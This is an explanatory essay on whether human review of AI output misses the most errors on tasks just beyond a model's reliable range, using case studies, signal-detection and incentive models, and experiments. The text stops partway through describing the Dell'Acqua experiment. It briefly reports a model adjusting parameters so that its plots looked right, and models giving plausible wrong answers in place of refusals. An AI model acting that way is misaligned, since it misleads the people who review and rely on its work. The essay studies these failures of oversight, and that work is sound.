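# Is human oversight weakest just beyond what an AI can reliably do?

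## The claim and three ways to measure it

In its simplest form, human oversight of AI means that a person reviews an AI system's output and decides whether to rely on it. Programmers do this with generated code, lawyers with drafted filings, and scientists with calculations and sometimes whole papers. This protects people only if the reviewer catches the errors that matter. One worry is that reviewers miss most errors on tasks slightly harder than those the system handles reliably, because its answers still look right and its success on easier tasks leads reviewers to trust it. This remains an open question, partly because the claim can be read in at least three ways, and evidence for one reading can count against another.

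### A wrong formula that looked natural

In *Vibe physics* (2026), Matthew Schwartz, a physics professor at Harvard, gives a first-hand account of an error of this kind. Schwartz supervised Claude Opus 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, through a real research calculation using only text instructions. Language models could already do first-year graduate coursework, so Schwartz chose the sort of project a second-year student gets, a well-defined problem with established methods that Schwartz could also solve without the model. It concerned the debris from colliding electrons and positrons, at a point where the usual approximations break down.

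After three days, the model had written a 20-page draft with professional-looking equations and plots that matched expectations, though some matched only because the model had adjusted parameters. Schwartz went through several rounds of correction, but the formula on which every later result depended was still wrong. The model had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz did not notice at first because the formula "looked good and was natural". Confirming the error took hours, but the model then fixed it after one short instruction.

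In Nautilus' *AI Made Me Look Foolish. Then I Learned* (2026), the astrophysicist Paul Sutter recalls learning of an error in new code only while presenting it to collaborators. The code was a new version of VIDE, an algorithm that finds the empty regions between galaxies. Sutter had found AI "indispensable" in writing it, according to Tangermann (2026), in *A Scientist Was Presenting His Vibe-Coded New Work*. It was ten times faster than the old version, but Sutter thought its best feature was a more sophisticated treatment of the gaps and ragged boundaries of real surveys. Ten minutes into the talk, a collaborator remarked that something seemed off. That feature handled the edges of the surveys wrongly, which made everything downstream of it wrong as well.

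We know about both cases because somebody eventually noticed the mistake. They show that a plausible mistake can get past a capable expert. We would have to count such mistakes to learn how often this happens and whether it is more common near the edge of a model's ability.

### What a reviewer does

Reading the output is the smallest part of oversight. Schwartz told the model to check its draft against its own notes, which often exposed formulas that did not match. Schwartz also questioned a logarithm that looked out of place and asked for the field's standard cross-checks, such as testing whether a result reduces to a known one in a limiting case. Two other models then checked the detailed calculations, but Schwartz went through them again and found a few terms that all three models had missed.

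At every stage the reviewer also chooses when to stop. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who receive the same AI-drafted brief, which contains two wrong figures. One checks the draft against the company filings, corrects both figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. Judged by time alone, the second analyst is far more productive, and the errors turn up only when someone later relies on the figures.

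Some errors survive even diligent reading. *From Process to Evidence*, a 2026 paper on legal AI, separates errors of commission, such as an invented citation, from errors of omission, such as a controlling precedent that the draft leaves out. A reviewer can check a citation against the record, but nothing in the text points to a missing precedent, and the paper argues that the only way to find it is to redo the work. A benchmark in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) fits that argument. Litvak planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and ran the papers through a range of AI reviewers. The best system caught 71 and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. The benchmark tested only AI, so it is weak evidence about human reviewers, but a person reading the same pages would also see no sign of what was missing. An error that passes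 the visible checks and gives no outward sign of failure is a *silent defect*.

### The competence boundary

A model's *competence boundary* is the difficulty or kind of task at which its accuracy starts to fall from a level users can rely on. Where the boundary lies depends on how much accuracy the user requires. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) reviews measurements by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a human. A later analysis of METR's data found that tasks have to be about four times shorter for the success rate to reach 80%. The same task can therefore be inside the boundary for someone who wants a rough draft and well outside it for someone who needs a correct answer.

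The boundary is also uneven, so tasks that look equally hard to people can fall on either side of it. Researchers call this the *jagged frontier*, a phrase from the title of a 2023 experiment in which consultants did worse with AI than without it on a task just outside the frontier. MIT Sloan's *What is the jagged AI frontier?* defines it by the "nonintuitive strengths and weaknesses" of AI relative to people. Margondai and colleagues collect scores from 2023 that show this unevenness. On graduate-level science questions, experts with doctorates scored 65% and the best model scored 39%. On another test, whose questions people found simple, people scored 92% and GPT-4 with plugins scored 15%. The unevenness can also appear within a single project. Schwartz's model compiled and ran an old Fortran program, then had trouble with factors of two. How hard a task would be for a human reviewer is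 therefore a poor guide to whether the model is likely to fail at it.

The boundary also moves. According to METR's 2025 figures, the length of task that models complete half the time doubled about every seven months from 2019. Models passed the experts on those graduate-level science questions within roughly a year. Schwartz thought the same project would have been impossible three months earlier. A finding that people miss a model's errors on a particular task may therefore be out of date by the time it is published, because the next model does that task correctly. A finding about how oversight varies with a task's position relative to the boundary might last longer. Similarly, what reviewers learned about the last model's weak spots may not hold for the next one.

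All this would matter less if models marked their own limits. Three properties bear on whether they can:

- *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and actual accuracy, so that answers given at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.
- *Discrimination* is how well a confidence score separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often measure it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one: 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.
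- *Abstention* means that a model declines to answer, or hands the task to a person, instead of giving an answer likely to be wrong.

Confidence scores can be well calibrated but poor at discriminating between right and wrong answers. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every question is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for deciding which answers to check.

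A different response is to strengthen the reviewer. *Scalable oversight* covers methods, usually with AI help, for supervising AI work that people cannot judge well unaided. These methods are most needed for *hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks*, which lack clear success criteria and which people judge with systematic errors. Deciding whether a research direction is promising could be one such task.

### Four quantities

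The claim becomes testable once "weakest" has a number attached. Four quantities do most of the work.

- The *error rate*, e, is the share of a model's outputs that are wrong on a given set of tasks.
- The *miss rate*, m, is the share of those wrong outputs that the reviewer accepts as right.
- The *undetected-error rate*, u, is the share of all outputs that are both wrong and accepted. It follows that u = e × m: if 20 outputs in 100 are wrong and the reviewer accepts 6 of the 20, then e is 20%, m is 30% and u is 6%.
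- *Assistance loss* is how much less accurate people are with the AI than without it on the same tasks: A(without) − A(with), where A is the share of tasks that people get right. It is negative when the AI helps.

Lijo arrives at nearly the same set of measures from the study of productivity, calling undetected errors "escaped defects" and assistance loss "excess escapes". Lijo's model of checking assumes that reviewers correctly repair every defect they find. But real reviewers may replace a wrong answer with another wrong one, or overrule the AI when it was right, and these mistakes count toward assistance loss but not toward u.

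A high miss rate does not by itself prove carelessness. *Overreliance* means accepting an AI's output when one's own judgement or a feasible check would have shown it to be wrong. Some misses are not overreliance, because no feasible check existed. Lijo adds that a worker who knows exactly how often the model errs, but has little to lose from an error, will also check very little. From the outside, that worker looks the same as one who trusts the model too much. Telling them apart takes an experiment in which the stakes vary or people are told the true error rate.

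### Three readings

On the most literal reading, the claim is that the miss rate, the share of wrong outputs a reviewer accepts, peaks just past the boundary of what the AI can reliably do. To test this, a researcher needs outputs known to be wrong on grounds independent of the reviewer, and a record of which ones the reviewer accepted. Wrong outputs are scarce where the model is reliable, so the researcher must either collect a great many reviews or plant errors, as Litvak did. Litvak notes that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers. That gap is serious for this reading, because the worry is that a model's own errors near its boundary look unusually convincing. The researcher should also count false alarms, which Litvak did not measure, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a miss rate of zero.

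The claim may instead be that the undetected-error rate, u, peaks just past the boundary. This rate is the share of outputs reaching the user that contain an unnoticed error, and it matters most to the people affected by the results. To measure it, the researcher audits a random sample of all the outputs, including those the reviewer accepted, and does not need to know e and m separately. The samples have to be large when errors are rare. By Lijo's arithmetic, a researcher must audit 352 drafts and find no defects to show with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are defective. Since u is the product of e and m, a rise in the model's error rate can make u peak where the miss rate does not.

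A third version of the claim, based on assistance loss, is that people are worst off compared with working alone just past the boundary. Neither the miss rate nor the undetected-error rate can test this, because both leave out how people would have done unaided. Testing it requires a comparison group without the AI, random assignment, and an audit of both groups' finished work by someone who does not know which group produced it. The result depends heavily on the people studied. An expert can lose a great deal of accuracy, but someone who could not have done the task alone has none to lose, however many wrong answers they accept.

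Whichever quantity a study measures, a single test task can show that oversight is poor at one level of difficulty, but not that it is better on either side. Testing the claim takes at least three levels: one where the model is reliable, one just past the frontier and one well beyond it. Because the frontier is jagged, researchers have to set those levels by testing the model alone, not by asking people what looks hard. Even then, tasks that are harder for the model are usually harder for the reviewer too, so the miss rate may keep rising with difficulty. Oversight would then be weaker past the frontier than inside it, but weakest far beyond it, and the claim would be false.

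### Bainbridge's ironies

The worry is much older than language models. Bainbridge (1983) described it in *Ironies of Automation* for industrial process plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers regard the human operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. The operator is left to do the tasks the designers couldn't automate and to watch the machine.

People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. She argues that operators will not monitor a system effectively if it has worked acceptably for a long time. A deeper difficulty is that the operator has to check a machine that engineers installed because it does the work better, which Bainbridge calls "an impossible task". The operator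 cannot retrace the machine's decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. If the machine is there because human judgement was inadequate, that judgement is a poor basis for accepting or rejecting what it does.

Meanwhile, the operator loses skill through lack of practice, although handling a breakdown takes more skill than normal operation. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it can no longer be controlled, so she proposed that automatic systems "should fail obviously". *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a follow-up three decades later, found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

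Schwartz's formula is a good example of a failure that was not obvious. To measure oversight, Margondai and colleagues recommend that organisations slip known errors into AI output and record how many the reviewers catch. Bainbridge thought it was a mistake to raise a machine's failure rate artificially to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the machine. If she was right, planting many errors would change the trust that the test is meant to measure.

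Her argument ties poor monitoring to a long run of good performance. By itself, this implies that the miss rate would be highest where failures are rarest, well inside the range the machine handles reliably. The peak would be just past that range only if people carried trust earned on easier tasks over to harder ones, and kept it for a while after errors there became common.

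## Why reviewers might miss most errors just past the reliable range

Bainbridge's argument is about the miss rate, m. The undetected-error rate, u = e × m, also depends on the model's error rate, e, which rises past the boundary and pushes u up. For u to come down again, m has to shrink by a larger factor than e grows. If e doubles, for example, m has to fall by more than half. Whether oversight is weakest just past the boundary therefore depends on what reviewers do as errors become common, and on how soon they notice the change.

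### A worked example

Signal detection theory is a standard way to analyse yes-or-no judgements. It separates sensitivity, which is how different correct and incorrect items look to the person judging, from the criterion, which is how suspicious an item must look before the person objects.

Suppose a reviewer feels some level of suspicion, x, about each output. For right outputs, x follows a standard bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For wrong outputs, the curve has the same shape but its mean is d′ ("d-prime"), which measures the reviewer's sensitivity. Suppose d′ is 1.5. A randomly chosen wrong output then looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one about 86% of the time, so this reviewer is fairly good at telling them apart. The reviewer rejects every output for which x is above a threshold, c, called the criterion. The share of wrong outputs that get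 through is Φ(c − d′), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z.

Where to put the criterion depends on how common errors are. A level of suspicion x is exp(d′x − d′²/2) times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one. Before the reviewer looks, the odds that an output is wrong are e/(1 − e). A reviewer who minds both kinds of mistake equally should reject an output when the product of those two numbers is greater than 1. That happens when x is above d′/2 + ln((1 − e)/e)/d′, so the miss rate is

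m = Φ(−d′/2 + ln((1 − e)/e)/d′).

The table works this out for five error rates. The figures are an illustration, not data.

| Outputs that are wrong (e) | Right outputs rejected | Miss rate (m) | u if the reviewer knows e | u if the reviewer still believes e is 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | under 0.1% | 97% | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 20% | 5% | 57% | 11.4% | 19.3% |
| 35% | 12% | 37% | 12.9% | 33.9% |
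| 50% | 23% | 23% | 11.3% | 48.4% |
| 80% | 57% | 5% | 3.8% | 77.4% |

At an error rate of 2%, the reviewer misses nearly every error without being careless. Errors are so rare that most suspicious-looking outputs are correct, so rejecting more of them would lead to more mistakes overall. As errors become more common, a reviewer who knows this becomes stricter, so m falls with each row of the table. But u rises to a peak of about 13%, when roughly a third of the outputs are wrong, and then falls.

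Whether that counts as "just past" the boundary is debatable, because the peak is broad. u stays above 11% at every error rate from 20% to 50%, and tasks in METR's data get about four times longer over that range. Higher stakes make the peak lower and move it closer to the reliable range. If accepting a wrong output is ten times as bad as rejecting a right one, the same reviewer becomes much stricter, and u peaks at only about 2%, when around one output in ten is wrong.

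Holding d′ fixed is optimistic, since tasks that are harder for the model are usually harder to judge as well. But lower sensitivity does not remove the peak. In the extreme case, a reviewer who cannot tell right from wrong but knows e should accept everything until half the outputs are wrong and reject everything after that. Then u climbs to 50% and drops to zero, but the reviewer throws away a large number of good outputs.

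The peak does disappear if the reviewer doesn't know that e has changed. Suppose the reviewer learned on easy tasks that 2% of outputs are wrong, and still believes it. The criterion then stays where it was, m stays at 97%, and u rises with e, as in the last column, so oversight is weakest far beyond the boundary. The peak returns if the reviewer eventually notices the change. If that happens when the error rate is between 35% and 50%, u reaches at least 34% before dropping to 11%, which is much higher than it ever gets with the informed reviewer.

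Taken literally, the claim is that the miss rate itself peaks just past the boundary, which requires a further assumption. One possibility is that errors near the boundary look more convincing than errors on easy tasks. For example, suppose errors on easy tasks are obvious (d′ = 3) and occur in 2% of outputs. A reviewer who knows the error rate misses 42% of them. Just past the boundary, where the error rate is 20% and d′ has dropped to 1.5, the reviewer misses 57%, or 97% if they still believe the error rate is 2%. Far beyond the boundary, a reviewer who knows that 80% of outputs are wrong misses 5% of the errors. Training that makes a model's errors look right could cause such a drop in d′.

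How many errors reviewers miss therefore depends heavily on what they believe about e. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) examines the hypothesis that people predict an AI's performance on a task from how hard the task is for humans. This works badly for a system that can beat people at difficult tasks but miscount the letters "r" in "strawberry". A reviewer who reasons this way will check less carefully when a task looks easy, whether or not the AI can do it reliably.

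### People miss rare things

The informed reviewer in the table misses more errors when errors are rare. Real people do this too, at least when they search images, and psychologists call it the *low-prevalence effect*. In a 2005 experiment recounted in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of trials that contained a target from 50% to 1%, and the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%. The formula above predicts a larger rise, from 7% to about 53%.

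Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's regular breast screening over nine months, so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases together, half of which showed cancer. According to a summary of the study, *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the later session.

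People also seem to track how often each kind of target turns up. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If checking AI output works the same way, a reviewer could be alert to a model's usual mistakes and still miss an unusual one.

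*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, people became less willing to report them, while their ability to detect them barely changed. Their criterion shifted towards "nothing there" by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, whereas sensitivity (d′) changed by 0.13 standard deviations, which could be chance. The smaller studies reported larger shifts, a sign of possible publication bias, so the 1.8 may be too high. The pattern still supports keeping d′ fixed when only the error rate changes, but it doesn't show what happens to d′ when the task gets harder.

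Reviewing AI output differs from these experiments because someone who checks a model's work seldom learns right away whether they were right. The shift was almost a full standard deviation larger when people got this feedback after every trial. Caruso and colleagues describe two tasks, spotting road hazards and picking out cancer cells among healthy blood cells, in which people without feedback showed little or no shift. In some sorting tasks, people without feedback shifted the other way, stretching a category to take in more cases as it became rare. A reviewer without feedback might then begin to see errors that aren't there.

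The same literature has some evidence that people carry expectations from one set of items to the next. In experiments that Caruso and colleagues review, people searched long blocks with few targets and no feedback, interspersed with short blocks with many targets and feedback. They remained more willing to report a target after the short blocks ended. In another experiment, researchers falsely told people that they had missed targets, and those people went on to find more. So the criterion seems to depend on the rate people expect, which may differ from the true rate. The worry about AI involves the opposite change, from rare errors to common ones, but it depends on the same kind of carry-over.

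Some misses come from wandering attention, which a lower threshold for suspicion won't fix. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for targets that appeared on either 10% or 50% of trials, and found that people missed the rare targets mainly because their minds wandered.

### When checking is worth the trouble

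So far the reviewer has examined every output at no cost. In practice a check takes time, and it pays only if

e × (chance that the check finds an error) × (loss averted) > cost of the check.

Suppose a check costs $20 of a worker's time, finds half of the errors, and averts a $1,000 loss for each error found. Checking then saves an average of $500 times the error rate, e, which exceeds $20 only when e is above 4%. Below that rate, a sensible worker doesn't check and so misses every error.

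As e increases, u rises to 4%, drops to 2% as soon as checking becomes worthwhile, and then rises again, passing 4% when e reaches 8%. So u has a small peak at the edge of the range where people can reasonably trust the model without checking, but this peak is the highest point only if checks get better as errors become more common.

Checks may well get worse as tasks get harder, because a harder task usually takes longer to check and the check is less likely to find the mistake. If a check costs $80 and finds only a quarter of the errors, the error rate above which checking is worthwhile rises from 4% to 32%. A model could then be wrong on three tasks in ten and its user would still have no reason to check. This is perhaps the simplest reason to expect reviewers to miss errors past the reliable range, because it applies even when the user is diligent and knows the error rate, e.

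The threshold also depends on who bears the loss. If an error costs the company $1,000 but the worker only $100, the worker in the original example should start checking when 40% of outputs are wrong, while the company would want checks from 4%. At error rates between 4% and 40%, the company has assigned someone to review the AI's outputs, but that person doesn't check them.

### Paying for vigilance

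Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that paying workers to close this gap becomes more expensive as AI improves, a problem they call the *human-AI contracting paradox*. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's magazine, outlines their argument. When the AI is almost always right, a worker who checks carefully and one who checks nothing produce nearly the same results. An employer who sees only the results must therefore offer a very large reward for the rare cases in which they differ.

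In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general result and treat Bastani and Cachon's as a special case. In their model, the share of final outputs that are wrong is again e × m. They show that if pay rises linearly with accuracy, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/e. Under any payment rule that depends only on accuracy, the pay needed still grows without limit as e approaches zero, although the lower bound they prove for this general case grows more slowly.

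In a simple model, the pay needed to keep a worker vigilant rises as errors become rarer. Suppose the share of errors a worker catches equals their effort, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that effort costs them half its square. If the employer pays R for each correct output and a share e of outputs are wrong before review, each unit of effort earns the worker R × e, and their best level of effort is also R × e. To have half of the errors caught, the employer must pay 2.5 per correct output when 20% of outputs are wrong, and 25 when 2% are wrong.

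If pay stays at 2.5 while the tasks get harder, the worker catches 5% of the errors at an error rate of 2%, half at 20%, and all at 40%. Under these assumptions, u peaks at 10%, when the error rate is 20%. With fixed pay, u rises and then falls as it did in the signal-detection example, but for a quite different reason. This again happens only because the worker knows how often the AI fails.

Knowledge at Wharton lists three other options a rational manager might choose: hold back on AI, trust it completely and accept occasional failures, or pick a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. It adds that oversight costs less when people can tell in advance where the AI is likely to fail. In Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon calls judging when to let the AI take a task a "third skill", alongside reviewing its output and fixing it. This skill is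 hard to acquire when the AI's frontier is jagged.

Yin and colleagues propose that the employer make the AI give a wrong answer on a small random share of tasks and pay workers a bonus for each one they correct, instead of paying for overall accuracy. The incentive then depends on how often the employer plants errors rather than on how often the AI makes its own. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the planted errors have to resemble natural ones, and evidence from visual search suggests that this condition is hard to meet. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, experimenters mixed in trials with known targets and gave feedback afterwards. People missed fewer rare targets, but the benefit depended on how often that particular target had appeared in the added trials. Reviewers may likewise improve mostly at finding the kinds of errors that are planted.

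### Handing the task over altogether

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI with some checking, or delegate it with none. The worker gains from success and loses from failure and from the effort they put in. If they find an error while checking, they redo the task.

Their condition for zero checking formalizes the inspection threshold. The worker does not check at all if the burden of the first bit of effort outweighs its expected benefit. That benefit is the AI's error rate, times the chance of detection per unit of effort, times the value of a correction. A correction is worth less than the full loss averted, because redoing the task takes work and may fail.

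In the model, a slight improvement in the AI can also move a worker from doing every task by hand to delegating all of them. This is because the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks they delegate, so the best share is always all or nothing.

With the paper's default values, a worker gets 75% of tasks right by hand, and a success is worth 14 units more to them than a failure. If doing a task by hand takes 1 unit of effort and the worker can't spot AI errors, they will delegate to save that effort as long as accuracy drops by less than 1/14, or about 7 percentage points. When the AI is right 65% of the time, the worker does the tasks by hand and gets 75% of them right. When it is right 70% of the time, the worker delegates everything without checking and only 70% of the results are right, so the more accurate AI leads to worse work even though the worker knows exactly how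 accurate it is.

One version of the claim concerns assistance loss. Suppose tasks get harder for the AI while the worker's own accuracy stays at 75%. The loss begins when the AI's accuracy drops below 75%, grows to about 7 points, and disappears when the worker goes back to working manually. It peaks a little beyond the point where the AI becomes less accurate than the worker, and how far beyond depends on how much effort the AI saves.

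Huang and colleagues report that the jumps persist when tasks vary in difficulty and when workers misjudge the AI. To show how the model could be fitted to data, they use one clinician's records, counting a case as a success only if all 14 diagnoses matched those of experts. Those records imply 17 successes in 38 cases for the clinician alone, 15 with the AI's output, and 14 for the AI alone. The fit suggests that the clinician detected only about 9% of the AI's errors. The fitted model also implies that this clinician would have done better without the AI, but a difference of two cases is too small to prove it.

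### Starting from the AI's draft

Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, argues that reading an AI's output makes the reviewer worse at thinking about the task. The models above include the possibility that a check fails, but not this effect. Siddique's subject is safety engineering, where analysts try to list every way a machine might cause harm. The errors that matter are therefore mostly omissions, and an engineer who starts from an AI-generated list may never think of the hazards missing from it.

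Siddique describes four ways reviewers could come to miss these errors. The AI's list shapes what engineers count as a hazard. Engineers spend most of their effort verifying the items on it, because that work has a clear end and shows progress. They doubt hazards they thought of but the AI did not. Managers who see a draft appear within minutes cut the time allowed for the whole analysis.

Each of these becomes a factor that multiplies the engineer's chance of finding something the AI missed. Siddique picks values of 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6, which multiply to about 0.1. Suppose the engineer alone finds 85% of the hazards and the AI alone finds 65%. An engineer who starts from the AI's list then finds fewer than one in eleven of the hazards it missed, so the two together find 68%, an assistance loss of 17 points. By Siddique's formula, the AI alone would have to find about 84% of the hazards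 for this way of working to match the engineer alone. If the engineer instead makes a list first and then asks the AI for gaps, the two together find about 90% in the model.

The size of the loss depends on the chosen values, which Siddique calls illustrative and did not measure. The factor of 0.3 contributes the most to the loss and is the easiest to question. It depends on the assumption that an engineer who spends 30% of their effort on independent search finds 30% as much. In the models of Yin and colleagues and Huang and colleagues, effort is assumed to have diminishing returns, so 30% of the effort would find more than 30% as much.

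The result also differs from the delegation model's in that the loss keeps growing as the AI gets worse, because this engineer always starts from the AI's list. If the AI found only 30% of the hazards and the four factors stayed the same, the engineer and the AI together would find 36%, a loss of 49 points. The loss would peak near the boundary only if the engineer saw that the list was poor and set it aside, which is hard when the list's faults are omissions.

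### The valley in automated driving

Researchers on automated driving have proposed a similar peak in risk, which Flemisch and colleagues (2016) called the "uncanny and unsafe valley" of automation. As a car takes over more of the driving, safety gets worse for a stretch in the middle, where the car does most of the driving but still needs a person to watch it and step in.

Flemisch and co-authors explain the idea in De Gruyter's *Automated Vehicles*. A car at the near edge of the valley is only partly automated, but drivers mistake it for a highly automated one, so they stop paying attention and are badly prepared when the car needs them. The example given is the first generation of Tesla's Autopilot and a fatal accident in 2016. A car at the far edge can drive itself most of the time, but has no safe way to stop if the driver fails to respond.

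*Human factors of transitions in automated driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) mentions both the valley and the *lumberjack hypothesis*, which holds that the more people automate, the worse they perform when the automation fails. A meta-analysis of 18 experiments supported the lumberjack hypothesis. The two ideas can both be true, even though the valley puts the greatest danger in the middle and the lumberjack hypothesis puts it at the top. The lumberjack hypothesis is about what happens once a failure has occurred, which resembles a claim about m, while the valley is about overall danger, which also depends on how often failures occur and so resembles a claim about u. If more advanced automation fails less often but people handle each failure worse, the frequency of failures multiplied by the harm from each can easily be greatest in the middle.

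If the valley applies to AI review, undetected errors would first become more common and then less common as models improve at a given kind of task. The worst period would come when a model is good enough that people stop checking its work but still needs checking. This prediction compares weaker and stronger models on the same task, whereas the claim about the competence boundary compares easier and harder tasks for the same model. The two agree only if people base their trust on the model's general reputation and don't adjust it from task to task.

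The valley is still a hypothesis. Flemisch and colleagues subtitled their chapter a "first sketch", and Lu and colleagues describe the valley as something researchers have argued for, supported by general findings that people cannot stay vigilant for long. A driver may also have only seconds to take control, while most reviewers, such as someone checking a calculation, can usually stop and think. The analogy applies best at the near edge of the valley, where people mistake a system that handles most of a job for one that handles all of it.

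## Experiments that change how hard the task is

Undetected errors can peak just past the boundary only if people reject more of an AI's answers as its errors become more common, and only experiments can show whether they do. The most direct test is to show people AI answers to questions ranging from very easy to very hard and record which wrong answers they accept.

### Judging answers from very easy to very hard

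Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, came close to running that test. They studied 32 language models from OpenAI's GPT family, Meta's LLaMA family, and the BLOOM family, built by the BigScience research collaboration. The newest dated from 2023, so the results are out of date as a description of what AI can do, but the findings about how people judged the answers may be less so.

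The researchers wanted to know whether users can tell where a model will fail. Early models could not add 20 and 183, so nobody used them as calculators. Later models could add 50-digit numbers, which gave people a reason to rely on them, but they sometimes failed at "Add 3913 and 92".

Zhou and colleagues used five kinds of task. For each, they found a measurable feature that tracks how hard people expect a question to be, then used a survey to convert it to a common scale from 0 to 100. A score of 70 means people expect the average person to fail about 70% of the time.

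| Task | What makes a question harder | Examples, with difficulty score |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | Number of digits to carry | 24427 + 7120 (35) |
| Anagrams | Number of letters | Seven letters (50); 16 letters (97) |
| Geography | Obscurity of the city | Largest city within 27 km of Toronto (92) |
| Science | People's own difficulty ratings | What light does in a diamond (37); missing reagents in a synthesis (nearly 100) |
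| Transforming text | Length of the text and amount of editing | Extracting the domain from an email address (39); listing a patient's drugs in alphabetical order (65) |

The models received every question in 15 wordings and produced about 4.2 million answers. A program sorted these into correct, incorrect and "avoidant", which covers refusals, evasions and text that is not an answer. In a separate study, people recruited online marked each answer they saw as correct, incorrect or avoidant, or said they were unsure. The dangerous mistake is marking an incorrect answer as correct.

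All the models got fewer questions right as difficulty rose, so human expectations did predict where the models would do badly. But the models had almost no range of easy questions that they always got right. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct even at the lowest difficulty. The exception was GPT-4 on science, where its results were almost perfect up to medium difficulty. Training on human feedback had also made the models much less likely to avoid answering, and plausible wrong answers replaced many refusals. Where models still avoided questions, the rate of avoidance seldom rose with difficulty.

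The people judging the answers did not make up for this. Zhou and colleagues looked for safe regions, where the model makes few errors and people catch most of them, but found them only for easy additions and for a wider range of anagrams.

Anagram solutions are easy to verify, even when the anagrams are hard to solve. Someone who could never unscramble 16 letters can still check whether a proposed word uses all of them. In the signal-detection model, the reviewer's sensitivity, d′, can therefore stay high on anagrams far too hard for people to solve unaided. But nothing about a city's name shows whether it is the largest city within 98 km of Altea. Easy checking seems to have protected people more than low difficulty did.

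### Why this counts against a peak

Errors became more common as the questions got harder, but Zhou and colleagues report that people did not reject answers more often. They could recognise the difficult questions but still often accepted wrong answers to them.

The implication for the miss rate, m, depends on whether people reject a constant share of wrong answers or of all answers. If it is a constant share of wrong answers, m is flat, and the undetected-error rate, u, rises in proportion to the error rate, e. If it is a constant share of all answers, m has to rise too. For example, if 20% of answers are wrong, and reviewers miss 30% of the errors and wrongly reject 10% of the right answers, they reject 22% of answers overall. If 60% of answers are wrong, and reviewers still reject 22% overall and 10% of the right ones, they must be missing 70% of the errors, so u rises from 6% to 42%.

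Either way, the results support the idea that human review fails past the boundary. They also count against a peak there, because review keeps failing further out, where there are more errors to miss. The participants had a good clue that errors had become common, but they behaved like the reviewer in the earlier worked example who never notices this.

However, they did not miss most errors. Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers*, drawing on Nature's news coverage, reports that people accepted roughly 10% to 40% of wrong answers. Higher figures exist for other material. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested four kinds of support for people answering questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with AI advice. With the best kind, an explanation written by a language model, people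 agreed with 89.2% of the AI's correct answers but chose the right answer in only 47.5% of the cases where the AI was wrong. In some of the remaining cases, people may have rejected the AI's answer and chosen another wrong one, so m was at most 52.5%. The experiment did not grade its questions by difficulty, so it gives the height of the curve at one place but not its shape.

Zhou's curves do not refute the claim, mainly because most of these models were not reliable at any level of difficulty. If a model gets four in ten of the easiest questions wrong, reviewers have no chance to build up trust in it and then extend that trust to questions that are too hard for it. Testing for a peak would require a model that is almost always right up to some level of difficulty, and reviewers who have used it within that range for a while.

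The curves also plot mistakes against how hard tasks are for people, not against distance from a given model's boundary. Different models begin to fail at different points, so a curve that combined answers from several models could smooth out any peaks just past their individual boundaries.

Finally, the participants were mostly not experts. Zhou and colleagues chose them so that they could compare one population's expectations across all five tasks, but the average person cannot tell a right answer about missing reagents from a wrong one, however hard they try. Their d′ on the hardest science questions is close to zero, while an organic chemist might do far better. One researcher who commented for Science Media Centre Spain raised the same point and noted the absence of GPT-4o and o1, but added that a study like this has to fix its list of models at some stage. Zhou and colleagues also left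 out models that use sophisticated reasoning techniques or external tools, such as a calculator, which would let a model add 3913 and 92 correctly.

### A task chosen to fall outside the frontier

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, made the phrase "jagged frontier" popular. For their experiment, the researchers picked one realistic task that they knew the AI would get wrong, rather than covering a range of difficulty. They ran the experiment in 2023 with GPT-4, and the journal Organization Science published the paper in March 2026.

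The researchers randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write prompts. Because this design includes a group without AI, it measures assistance loss, which Zhou's does not.

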